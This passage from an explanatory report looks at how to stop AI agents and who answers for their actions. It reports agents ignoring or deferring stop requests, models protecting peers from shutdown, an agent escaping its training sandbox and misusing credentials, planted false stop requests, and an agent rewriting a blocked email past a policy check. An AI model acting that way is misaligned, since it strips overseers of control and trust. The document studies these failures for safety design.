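| SWE-chat (developers' real sessions with coding agents) | 96.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

Biyani and colleagues report the middle column of percentages as non-compliance. The last column holds replies with neither a stop nor any work on the task, such as empty or malformed ones. After such a reply, a real agent might halt or take another step, depending on its harness. How often the model stopped is therefore the better measure of whether stop requests work, and on Terminal-Bench almost one request in ten did not produce a stop.

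Non-compliance rates differed a good deal between models. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), had a rate of 11.7% on Terminal-Bench and 6.1% on SWE-chat, but only 0.9% on SWE-bench. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest rate on SWE-bench, 3.6%, and reached 8.5% on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6-Sol, Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 stayed below 0.5% everywhere. A company could make its agents somewhat easier to stop by choosing a different model, but it would need to test the model on its own kind of work.

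The wording of the request mattered too. Non-compliance was lowest in all three sets when the request cancelled the task, perhaps because cancelling removes the reason to finish. On SWE-bench, it was highest when the request warned about the token budget. Some models treated that warning as a reason to hurry, and Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The six requests differ in several ways, so these comparisons can't show which words mattered.

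Another model sorted the reasons agents gave for not stopping. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason, at 39%, was that the request looked suspicious. Most of those responses came from Qwen, and few of them used the signature check that would have shown whether the request was genuine. On SWE-chat, the most common reason, at 26%, was that the task came first. In a further 18.5% of the SWE-chat cases, the agent accepted the stop in words but chose the command that defers it, a mistake that would leave a real agent running just as a refusal would. On SWE-bench, half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason.

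Models did not always stop, even after a check confirmed the sender. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant responses came after such a check. Models confirmed the sender in most SWE-chat tests, so this share can be high even if they rarely failed to comply after confirming. Qwen, for example, was non-compliant in 5.4% of the SWE-chat tests where it confirmed the sender and in 12.3% of the rest.

None of these tests used a live agent. The researchers blocked the commands that models proposed, and a model that "stopped" had only written the right word. They tested only software tasks, and did not test whether an agent would act in advance to prevent anyone from asking it to stop. Models may also behave better when a situation looks like a test. Two other models rated the transcripts from 0 to 1 on how much they resembled evaluations. The average scores were 0.95 and 0.98 for the two benchmarks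 and 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 for a separate collection of genuine transcripts. The SWE-chat results are therefore probably the best guide to ordinary use, though the judges' scores don't measure what the tested models had recognised.

### Who is asking

An agent that reads email, catalogues and web pages will come across text from many people, some of whom might want to stop it. A competitor could place a false shutdown notice in a catalogue and leave the furniture company without screws. So an agent should stop for the right people and no one else, which it can do reliably only if it can tell them apart from others.

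Before adding signatures, Biyani and colleagues sent the same six requests as plain text, which gave the models no way to check the sender. They also tested each model with 32 false requests planted in the data files, code and database results it read during Terminal-Bench tasks. A model failed these tests if it stopped.

Their published comparison of signed and unsigned requests counts empty and malformed replies as non-compliance only in the unsigned runs. The Terminal-Bench table below counts any outcome other than a stop as a failure in both sets of runs.

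| Model | Failed to stop, signed request | Failed to stop, unsigned request | Stopped for a planted false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

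Without signatures, the models that stopped most readily for genuine requests were mostly also the most likely to obey false ones. Gemini failed to stop for only 4% of genuine requests but obeyed 81% of false ones. Qwen obeyed no false requests but disregarded almost half of the genuine ones. A model that cannot check who is asking tends to ignore its operator or obey strangers, and training it to be more or less compliant would only reduce one of these faults by increasing the other.

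DeepSeek is an exception, with fairly low rates of both failures. The trade-off also looks weaker when genuine and planted requests use the same wording. All the planted requests used the message about a human overseer, which was the most effective of the six when it was genuine. Fable 5 failed to stop for only 4% of genuine unsigned requests with that wording, and Kimi and DeepSeek stopped every time. All three obeyed few of the planted copies, so they were probably using the text's position to guess its source. This helps, but a company shouldn't rely on that guess for its emergency stop.

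Signatures reduced failures for six of the seven models on Terminal-Bench and made no model worse on SWE-bench. The failure rate of the seventh, DeepSeek, rose from 6.7% to 28.5% on Terminal-Bench. A fifth of its replies in the signed runs contained neither a stop nor any work, so it may have had trouble with the stricter format that signatures required. A stop procedure should be simple enough for the agent to follow correctly on the first attempt.

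A good stop request therefore needs provenance, a record of where it came from. In ShutdownMod, the signature covers the text of the request, the task it applies to and when it was issued. If the signature covered only the text, anyone who obtained a genuine request could resend it a week later or send it to a different agent.

A signature shows which key signed the request, but the company still has to decide who holds a key. The night supervisor has no account in the purchasing software, so an agent that accepted only signed requests would be right to disregard her message at 2 a.m., even though she was the only person awake who knew about the orders. The company can fix this by giving someone on every shift a key. It might let only the buyer restart the agent, since an unnecessary halt overnight usually costs less than an unnecessary order.

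Software outside the agent can also check the signature. In ShutdownMod, a separate controller does this and reports the result to the model, which then decides what to do. If the controller can establish that an authorised person wants a halt, it could end the run itself. The halt would then not depend on the agent's cooperation, though cooperation would still help leave the agent's work in good order.

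### What an external stop has to reach

Four things can keep an agent's work going after someone tries to stop it: the running process, the credentials it uses, its sub-agents, and the actions it has already sent. The vendor's engineer has to deal with all four.

Operators often configure business software to restart automatically after a crash, so an engineer stopping an agent has to disable the restart as well as end the running process. Otherwise the agent may be running again within minutes.

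Credentials are the logins and payment details that let the agent order in the company's name. If the engineer revokes them, any process she has missed can keep proposing orders but cannot place them, so revocation is a good first step when nobody is sure how many processes are running. But somebody still has to cancel the 30 existing orders before 6 a.m., and that requires a login too. The company should therefore give the agent its own credentials, separate from those its staff use.

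Credentials can also spread. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) mentions an internal OpenAI model that published a researcher's access token in a public code repository. Ending that model's run would not have made the token safe. Other OpenAI agents used developer keys they had found online to reach data from the US Census Bureau. An operator can revoke the credentials it issued, but to get other people's revoked, it has to know which ones the agent used and find their owners.

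The engineer also needs a list of the agent's three sub-agents. The list should not come from the main agent, which may not cooperate and which she may already have ended. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown, and did so more often when they knew that other models were present. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating human attachment or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Whatever the explanation, it is safer for the harness to register each sub-agent when it starts and to end all of them on a single command.

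A halt doesn't cancel orders already sent, and one more may be on its way to a supplier as the engineer acts. Somebody has to find each order, check whether the company needs any of the goods, and cancel the rest. The supervisor's confirmation emails would serve as a rough list of the orders.

OpenAI's failure in September was in stopping the running process. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the timeline from the company's incident report. On 20 September an agent in training reached the public internet from an environment that should have kept it offline, and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a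 half hours after the alert.

The monitoring thus worked reasonably well, but the stop did not. Afterwards, OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and decided not to resume training that model.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system the company now uses to track and stop models' work in its research infrastructure. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. Every research job has an identifier, which the monitoring system sends to Control Room when it finds a reason to stop the job. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not.

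The delay occurs because the permission check uses stored copies of earlier answers, which can be up to 35 seconds out of date. OpenAI is working to make the halt immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the system fails closed, meaning it refuses every request that depends on Control Room until the service returns. A fault in Control Room therefore also halts harmless research.

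OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, lists the halt among the company's precautions for training, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on these measures, adds that training now runs without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online, which is the step that failed in September.

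The 35 seconds start when a person or the monitoring system decides to intervene. In the September incident, the alert took 12 minutes. If staff had acted as soon as they acknowledged it, a 35-second halt would have cut the total from more than two and a half hours to about 15 minutes, most of it spent noticing the problem.

The limit also applies only to research. 凤凰网 reports that Control Room covers all research jobs on OpenAI's frontier models and is spreading to other research, while the company's public services have separate arrangements for taking a model offline. So the furniture company could not count on a 35-second halt for an agent bought from a vendor, even if it ran on an OpenAI model.

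Of the four things an external stop has to reach, Control Room deals most directly with the running process, because it cuts off the agent's model and the agent cannot choose its next step without one. It would also reach sub-agents if their requests carried an identifier the system had marked. Cutting off the model does not in itself revoke a password or recall a message. A purchasing vendor could adapt the idea by having its harness check for permission before every order as well as before every model call. This would catch an order that the model had written but the harness had not yet sent.

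OpenAI can run such a system because it controls the models, the jobs and the machines. Stan reports that some experts doubt a single switch would be enough for large models in general, which run in data centres around the world that the developer may not always control. The developer of an open-weight model such as Qwen 3.8 27B cannot cut off a copy that somebody else is running. Qwen was also among the models least likely to heed a stop request on Terminal-Bench, so a company that builds an agent on it needs an external stop more and has to supply one itself.

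### Stopping in a safe state

An external stop can halt an agent in the middle of a task, when it may not be in a safe state (a condition in which a halted system does no further harm). The purchasing agent, for instance, would not be in a safe state after cancelling a standing delivery but before ordering the replacement.

Driverless cars have the same problem, with higher stakes. A car that stops where it is may block a junction or an ambulance, so designers program cars to end a trip that goes wrong in what engineers call a minimal risk condition, often by pulling over out of traffic.

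On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision and responded as programmed, by pulling over. The car dragged her about 20 feet before it stopped again. Cruise gave this explanation the following month, when it recalled 950 cars to change the software.

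The car was already in the safest state available when it first stopped. It then injured her further with a manoeuvre meant to end the trip safely, because choosing the right manoeuvre required a correct picture of what had just happened, which the car lacked. A rule that the car must always stay put after a crash would have prevented the further injury, but it could kill a passenger if the car stopped on a railway crossing.

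Designers of purchasing agents have an easier job, because they can often arrange the work so that a halt at any point is tolerable. If the agent orders the replacement before it cancels the old delivery, a halt between the two steps leaves the company with too many screws instead of none. Where no such sequence exists, the harness can record which tasks are half finished so a person can complete or undo them.

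Cruise also failed to account properly for the crash. Its written report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, left out the dragging, although the car had recorded it and staff knew about it by the next morning. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had tried to show officials the full video in meetings, sometimes over poor internet connections, but had not mentioned the dragging themselves. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report.

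## Who can be asked to answer for an agent's actions

There was little doubt that Cruise had to explain the San Francisco crash. It had programmed the car and was running it, and NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. In the furniture case, it is less clear who should answer. The buyer gave the instruction, the vendor ran the harness and the laboratory trained the model, but none of them decided to buy screws by the box. Even with perfect records, the finance director would need some basis for choosing whom to question and for deciding whether that person deserved blame.

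### Three senses of responsibility

*Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Shoemaker, 2011) distinguishes three things people may mean when they call someone responsible. An act is attributable to a person if it reflects her character or deepest commitments. She is answerable for it if it makes sense to ask what reasons she took to justify it. She is accountable for it if others may sanction her, by anything from open resentment to punishment, for violating a basic demand of their relationship.

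His examples show that one of the three can apply without another. A mother may still love a son who has become a serial killer. Her love reveals something about her, but Shoemaker thinks asking her to justify it would be pointless, because it does not rest on reasons. A husband who gives his wife her least favourite flowers every anniversary owes her an answer, and she may be disappointed in him. If he has been having affairs, he is also open to her anger and to sanctions.

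In the furniture case, the finance director can reasonably ask the buyer why she let the agent order overnight without approval. The buyer might reply that the vendor had assured her the software would request approval before spending more than $1,000. If so, she would owe an explanation but not deserve a sanction. Neither conclusion depends on knowing which sub-agent placed the orders, because that would show what caused them but not anyone's character or reasons.

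Smith (2012) argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. In her version of the anniversary story, the wife finally loses her temper about the flowers. Her husband has done nothing new, so Smith sees no reason to think he now bears a different kind of responsibility. How harshly others may respond depends on how serious the failure was and on their relationship with him.

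Smith also holds people answerable for many things they never decided, because what a person overlooks can show what she considers important. On this view, the buyer may owe an explanation for the missing spending limit even if she never thought of setting one. Both philosophers allow the finance director to ask for reasons before she considers a penalty, so she does not need to settle their dispute.

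### Somebody to answer to

A person can, in principle, owe an explanation that nobody is in a position to demand. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European public institutions, therefore defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a manager, a court or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

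A published log does not meet this definition, because no particular forum has to examine it and nobody has to defend what it contains. A voluntary statement from the vendor would not meet it either if the company had no right to ask questions. Bovens includes possible consequences because they distinguish being held to account from merely providing information. These consequences can be informal, such as a damaged reputation.

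He also distinguishes accountability from control. Control includes orders, incentives and rules that direct conduct in advance, whereas accountability requires somebody to explain conduct afterwards. Halting the purchasing agent at 2 a.m. controls it but doesn't make anyone explain what it did. Accountability can still affect conduct in advance, since people who expect to be questioned may behave differently.

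Forums often face what political scientists call the problem of many hands, where so many people contributed to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who did what. Bovens describes four ways of dealing with it. The screw supplier can bill the company as a whole and ignore who was at fault. The company can hold the head of purchasing responsible and leave her to question her own staff. It can also hold every member of the department responsible, or judge each person by his or her own contribution. Bovens considers the last approach the fairest, but it requires the most evidence.

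### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers believe that a forum could have all the evidence it wanted and still find nobody to hold responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its name. It runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for a machine's action only if that person had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
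2. A machine that learns as it operates will do some things that its maker and operator can neither predict nor prevent.
3. Nobody else is a suitable candidate, and neither is the machine.
4. For some of what such machines do, therefore, it is not just to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias thinks that with ordinary machines, control passes from maker to operator through the operating manual or common knowledge. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. But suppose a lift that learns from a building's traffic strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and that such errors are an unavoidable part of learning by trial and error.

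Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault and that society then shares the cost. He worries that such cases will become more common, because people will not give up machines that can do things simpler machines cannot.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the argument to an autonomous weapon that commits what would normally be a war crime. The designers built the weapon to choose for itself, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine that cannot suffer would be pointless. Sparrow adds that a war can be just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, whereas Matthias calls for changes in moral practice and law.

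The purchasing agent fits the second premise fairly well. It acted on a catalogue page that neither the vendor nor the laboratory had seen, though its model may not have learned anything since the vendor installed it.

### How much control responsibility requires

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges the first premise with the case of an engineer who builds and launches an autonomous vehicle alone. She cannot control or precisely predict what it will do, and she makes no effort to reduce the risks. When it injures bystanders, she is plainly to blame because she controlled the decision to launch and the care she took beforehand, even though she did not control the manoeuvre that caused the injuries. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn buyers of the dangers.

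Königs then argues that a machine's autonomy cannot excuse malice, recklessness or negligence. A responsibility gap would exist only if someone acted with due care and was blameless because the machine was autonomous, but would have deserved blame for the same behaviour with an ordinary machine. He does not rule such cases out, but says that nobody has specified them.

The same reasoning answers a common worry about incentives. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, fear that people who can legitimately escape blame will try less hard to prevent harm. Königs replies that only people who took care escape blame, so the incentive to take care remains. He replies to Sparrow that an army can spare civilians and use proportionate force whether or not anyone is responsible for each death. If the point is to show respect for the dead, there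 are other ways, such as building monuments.

Königs seems right that unpredictability is a poor excuse for carelessness. However, he stipulates that his engineer designs, builds and operates the vehicle alone, to set aside the problem of many hands. The furniture case is largely a problem of many hands. The buyer, the vendor and the laboratory may each have made a small and forgivable mistake, and the combined loss seems far too large to blame any one of them for.

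"Due care" is also hard to define for a new technology. Other critics of the gap, Simpson and Müller, compare autonomous machines with bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable precautions for a bridge are, but people disagree about the standard for AI. They add that engineers should not set that standard alone, since courts have become less willing to let doctors decide what counts as medical negligence. A buyer who let an agent place $3,000 orders overnight might not be careless if she had never heard of problems with agents, but a later buyer who had read about her case and did the same probably would be.

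In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new technology, so Matthias is wrong to think that it fails when the old conditions are not met. The three senses of responsibility partly support this argument. Even if nobody deserves blame for the screws, the finance director can still demand reasons from the buyer and the vendor. But this does not show whom to punish, and demanding reasons achieves little if nobody can give them.

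### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the debate treats several problems as one. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, three concerning what people owe after something has happened and one concerning their duties beforehand.

| Gap | What is missing | In the furniture case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | The buyer, the vendor and the laboratory each have a reasonable excuse |
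| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain the decision to people who ask | The buyer cannot tell her manager why the agent kept ordering |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a public body's decision to the public | None, but a city council using the same software would have this gap if the vendor kept its workings secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | The buyer and the vendor each assume that the other has set a spending limit |

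Königs deals mainly with culpability, so his argument largely does not address the other three responsibility gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace those gaps partly to organisations and contracts. In some US states, for instance, private contractors could not or would not explain errors in software that allocated welfare benefits.

Better explanations of how models work would not close all four gaps. An explanation may come long after the event and make sense only to a few specialists. It may also be unnecessary, because a commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can be culpable even if nobody explains why it fired.

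Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, a harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of someone such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator. They think the real question is whether the machine's risk is acceptable. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, welcomes some gaps because handing a tragic choice to a machine can relieve people of a heavy burden, but few purchasing decisions involve such a choice.

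In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne argues against Königs that nobody can consistently believe in a responsibility gap and be indifferent to it, because the word "gap" implies that something is missing. The dispute is partly about words, since Königs says that if a gap is a problem by definition, then his claim is that there are no gaps.

### Volunteering to answer

Someone could also agree to be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. The volunteer knows what she is agreeing to, so this is less arbitrary than choosing someone to blame afterwards. It still seems odd to blame or punish her for a decision she did not make and could not have foreseen.

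Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?*, rejects that proposal and defends a more modest one. A person can make herself answerable for a harm by saying so, even after it has happened, much as she can give permission by saying so. She then owes the victims an explanation but does not become guilty. The furniture company could apply this by naming an executive who will explain anything its agents do. She would need access to the vendor's records to give those explanations.

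### Tracking and tracing

The idea of meaningful human control began in debates about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and diplomats wanted people to keep real control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turned the idea into two conditions that designers can aim for.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can and cannot do, knows that others may rightly hold her responsible for it, and is able to fulfill that responsibility.

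In both conditions, "system" includes the people and organisations around the machine. If the furniture company had required a clerk to approve large orders, the system as a whole might have tracked the buyer's reasons even though the model misread the catalogue. Some machines can meet the tracking condition without a supervisor. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest the example of a self-driving car in a dedicated lane with signs it can read.

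Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require more for control of a machine than a button that reliably stops it, though an engineer might consider that enough. A person can have such a button while the machine does things that serve nobody's reasons.

Tracking overlaps with stoppability, because an authorised person's wish to halt a system is one of the reasons the system should respond to. But the purchasing agent failed to track the buyer's reasons from its first order at 11 p.m., and a perfect halt three hours later would not have changed that. Tracking is closer to alignment, except that people can respond to the relevant reasons when the model does not.

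Tracing corresponds to the part of answerability that concerns who must account for an agent's actions, but it also requires that person to have understood what she was in charge of. Even excellent logs would not satisfy this requirement if they led to someone without that understanding.

The same person must also have both of the qualities that tracing requires. Suppose the vendor's engineer knew that the model sometimes misread units but did not think it was her job to protect the company's money, while the buyer knew that protecting the money was her own job but had never heard of the fault. Neither would meet the condition, because each had only one of the qualities. A warning from the vendor, with some training in how to respond, could have solved this before Monday evening.

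Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, similarly proposes replacing the single idea of a responsibility gap with epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. The finance director faces an epistemic responsibility gap if somebody is responsible but she cannot find out who. The night supervisor's case is a control misalignment, because she was well placed to stop the agent but had no means of doing so.

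### The person nearest the controls

When responsibility is hard to assign, it often falls on whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Someone who had little real control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

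One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but an indicator light led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. Many early accounts blamed the operators, although the control room's design had misled them.

In 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the operator in the driver's seat but not the company. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the legal process in this case relied on too narrow an idea of control. The case fits Elish's pattern only in part, because investigators found that the operator had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash. The investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop watching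 a machine that usually works.

The night supervisor could easily become a moral crumple zone. Suppose the company gives her a key to stop the agent but does not tell her what normal ordering looks like. The agent would be easier to stop, but the next time something goes wrong, managers will ask why she did not use the key and may wrongly blame her. To avoid this, the company would have to show her the agent's limits and recent orders, and assure her that she won't get into trouble for a false alarm.

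### Whether an agent can answer for itself

An agent can explain its actions in seconds, but one difficulty with letting it answer for them is that its explanation may be false. The agent that ordered 72 eggs, for example, gave a reason that turned out to be false. People do this too. Smith discusses research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt suggesting that they often make moral judgements quickly and construct the reasons afterwards.

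In *Find the Gap* (2024), Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant argue that such findings undermine the usual case for a responsibility gap. If people often lack insight into their own conduct and full control over it, then knowledge and control cannot separate them from machines. People nevertheless hold each other responsible, partly because the practice helps them become better agents. Vallor and Vierkant argue that the real gap is one of vulnerability. A person who has to answer to someone she has harmed can lose that person's trust, feel ashamed or suffer in other ways. People are asked to depend on an AI system, but it is not vulnerable to them in return.

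Tigard's position supports the opposing view, because he thinks people's practices of holding others responsible can extend to technological entities. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* goes further and considers punishing the robots themselves. Smith does not discuss machines, but her theory could also support the opposing view. On her account, conduct makes a person answerable when it reflects that person's own judgements about reasons. Anyone who thought an agent made such judgements could call it answerable without first showing that it could be hurt.

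Corporations are a harder case for Vallor and Vierkant, because a company has no feelings, yet courts and regulators routinely make companies account for what they do. They would likely reply that a company has money, a reputation and staff who care what happens to it, so a forum can impose consequences that matter to somebody. Today's agents generally have none of these. The furniture company could switch its agent off, but an agent that worked as Thornley proposes would have no preference about how long it ran. That would make the agent easy to stop, but it would also make shutdown useless as a penalty.

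On present evidence, Vallor and Vierkant have the better case. The purchasing agent can give information and answer questions, which is part of what Bovens requires, but it has nothing to lose by answering badly. The finance director should treat its explanation as one more piece of evidence. "I misread the unit" may well be a true account of the screws, but to learn why the company let software spend $30,000 an hour overnight without anyone's approval, she will have to ask a person.

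## What records must contain to show who did what

The finance director needs to know roughly what happened on Monday night before she can question anybody usefully. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an agent's records must contain for this. Auditability is the half of answerability that concerns evidence. In the paper, a system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to determine whether it complied with policy and who was responsible for any violation.

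### Five parts of an audit verdict

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an audit should deliver and work back to the records needed to reach it. The verdict has five parts, and each depends on a different property of the records. They call these properties dimensions.

| Part of the verdict | Dimension | What the finance director needs for each order |
|---|---|---|
| The action | Action recoverability | What the agent ordered, from whom and at what price, and how the supplier replied |
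| Its context | Lifecycle coverage | Any blocked attempts, retries or approvals before the order |
| Compliance with a stated policy | Policy checkability | Whether the order broke the company's spending rules |
| The component or chain responsible | Responsibility attribution | The links from the supplier's ordering tool back to the buyer |
| Protection of the evidence | Evidence integrity | Assurance that nobody has altered the entry since |

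A log can include every action and still omit details an auditor needs. Suppose an agent places 30 orders, and an auditor needs five facts to reconstruct each one: time, supplier, item, quantity and price. A log that lists all 30 orders but keeps only the time and supplier covers 100% of the actions but only 40% of the necessary detail.

Records also need context, which is easier to overlook. In an example from the paper, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the message, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent behaved properly or found a way around the check.

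### How one missing field can defeat an audit

Suppose the furniture company requires the buyer's approval for any order above $1,000. The log records the time, supplier, item, quantity and price of all 30 orders, each of which cost more than $1,000, but it has no field for approvals. The log would be the same whether or not the buyer approved the orders, so the auditor's correct verdict on compliance is "undecidable".

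Nian and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a policy depends on a field that is missing from every recorded step that could have supplied it, nobody can tell from the record whether the agent complied. Logging more orders in the same format would not help. Without approval records, the auditor also can't check any other rule that depends on approvals, such as one for new suppliers, but could still check a rule against ordering after midnight.

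The result concerns only what an auditor can decide from the record alone. Other evidence, such as an email in the buyer's outbox, might still answer the question. The result also covers only rules that software can check mechanically. A rule such as "Order no more than the company reasonably needs" would require judgement even with a perfect log.

### From the last executor to the whole chain

Suppose the buyer asks the agent to restock from a monthly list that includes 300 screws. The agent reads the catalogue and passes the job to a sub-agent, which calls the supplier's ordering tool. At 11.06 p.m. the tool accepts an order for 300 boxes at $10 each, when three boxes would have been enough.

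| Field | Log that names only the last executor | Log that keeps the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11.06 p.m. | 11.06 p.m. |
| Action | 300 boxes of screws, $3,000 | 300 boxes of screws, $3,000 |
| Executor | Supplier's ordering tool | Supplier's ordering tool |
| Caller | Missing | Sub-agent 2 |
| Caller's instruction | Missing | From the purchasing agent: order 300 boxes |
| Original instruction | Missing | From the buyer: restock from the list, 300 screws |
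| Catalogue entry used | Missing | Box of 100 screws, $10 |
| Approval | Missing | None requested |

The shorter log proves that the order exists, but not whether the buyer typed the wrong quantity, the agent misread the catalogue, the sub-agent garbled its instructions or the tool mishandled the request. With the full chain, the finance director can see that the purchasing agent changed 300 screws to 300 boxes when it wrote to its sub-agent, and that the sub-agent and the tool then did as instructed.

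Nian and colleagues measure attribution by counting links back from the executor. The shorter log recovers one of the four links, and the longer log all four. Their main measure gives credit only for complete chains, so a log that recovered the tool, the sub-agent and the agent but not the buyer would score zero. To keep the buyer in the chain, the harness has to attach her identity and instruction to the job at the start and carry them through every handoff.

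Even accurate entries can mislead if the software has an odd rule for deciding when two records concern the same thing. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) shows that a system can apply such a rule consistently even though nobody has declared it. For example, the purchasing software might give a product a new identifier whenever the supplier edits its catalogue page. If the supplier edited the page on Tuesday, a search under the new identifier would miss Monday's orders, even though nobody had deleted or falsified anything.

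### Revealing an altered entry

Someone might edit the log to hide the missing approvals. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of text, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

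| Entry | Contents | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.00 p.m., first order, approval: none | Start of log | 4f1a |
| 2 | 11.06 p.m., second order, approval: none | 4f1a | 9c07 |
| 3 | 11.12 p.m., third order, approval: none | 9c07 | b2e5 |

Suppose somebody changes the approval in entry 2 from "none" to "buyer". An auditor who recomputes that entry's hash gets, say, e831, which doesn't match the original hash, 9c07, stored in entry 3. The forger could replace 9c07 with e831, but that would change entry 3's own hash, so they would have to update every later entry too.

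Someone who controls the whole log could alter it and recompute every hash. Nian and colleagues therefore rank hash chaining second-highest of four levels, above unprotected logs and logs that only allow additions, but below digitally signed logs, which an outsider can verify without relying on the system that produced them. If the vendor holds the signing key, it could still sign a false history. The furniture company could guard against this by receiving a copy of the latest hash every few minutes.

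Software can write a false entry, and hashing or signing that entry does not make it true. A signature added on Tuesday also cannot show that nobody changed the log on Monday night.

### Whether agents can keep such records

Nian and colleagues support their case with three studies, all using tools they built. In one, a program called Agent Audit examined the code of six open-source agent projects without running it. It reported 617 security findings and classed 269 of them as critical. Almost two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a model.

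This is weak evidence about records, because an insecure program may produce untrustworthy logs but could also keep excellent ones. The findings are also unconfirmed warnings, and only 134 were in the highest confidence tier. When a later version of the scanner checked OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of its 680 findings as probable false alarms.

A more persuasive study tested Aegis, software that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against policy, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. In the same step, Aegis writes a signed and hash-chained record of the call. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond,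 so few users would notice the delay.

Speed is therefore a poor reason for keeping no records, although records still take up storage and can compromise privacy. Aegis recorded the immediate executor and the session, but not the full chain of delegation. In the purchasing agent's case, its records would have shown that nobody approved the orders, but they might not have shown at which step 300 screws became 300 boxes.

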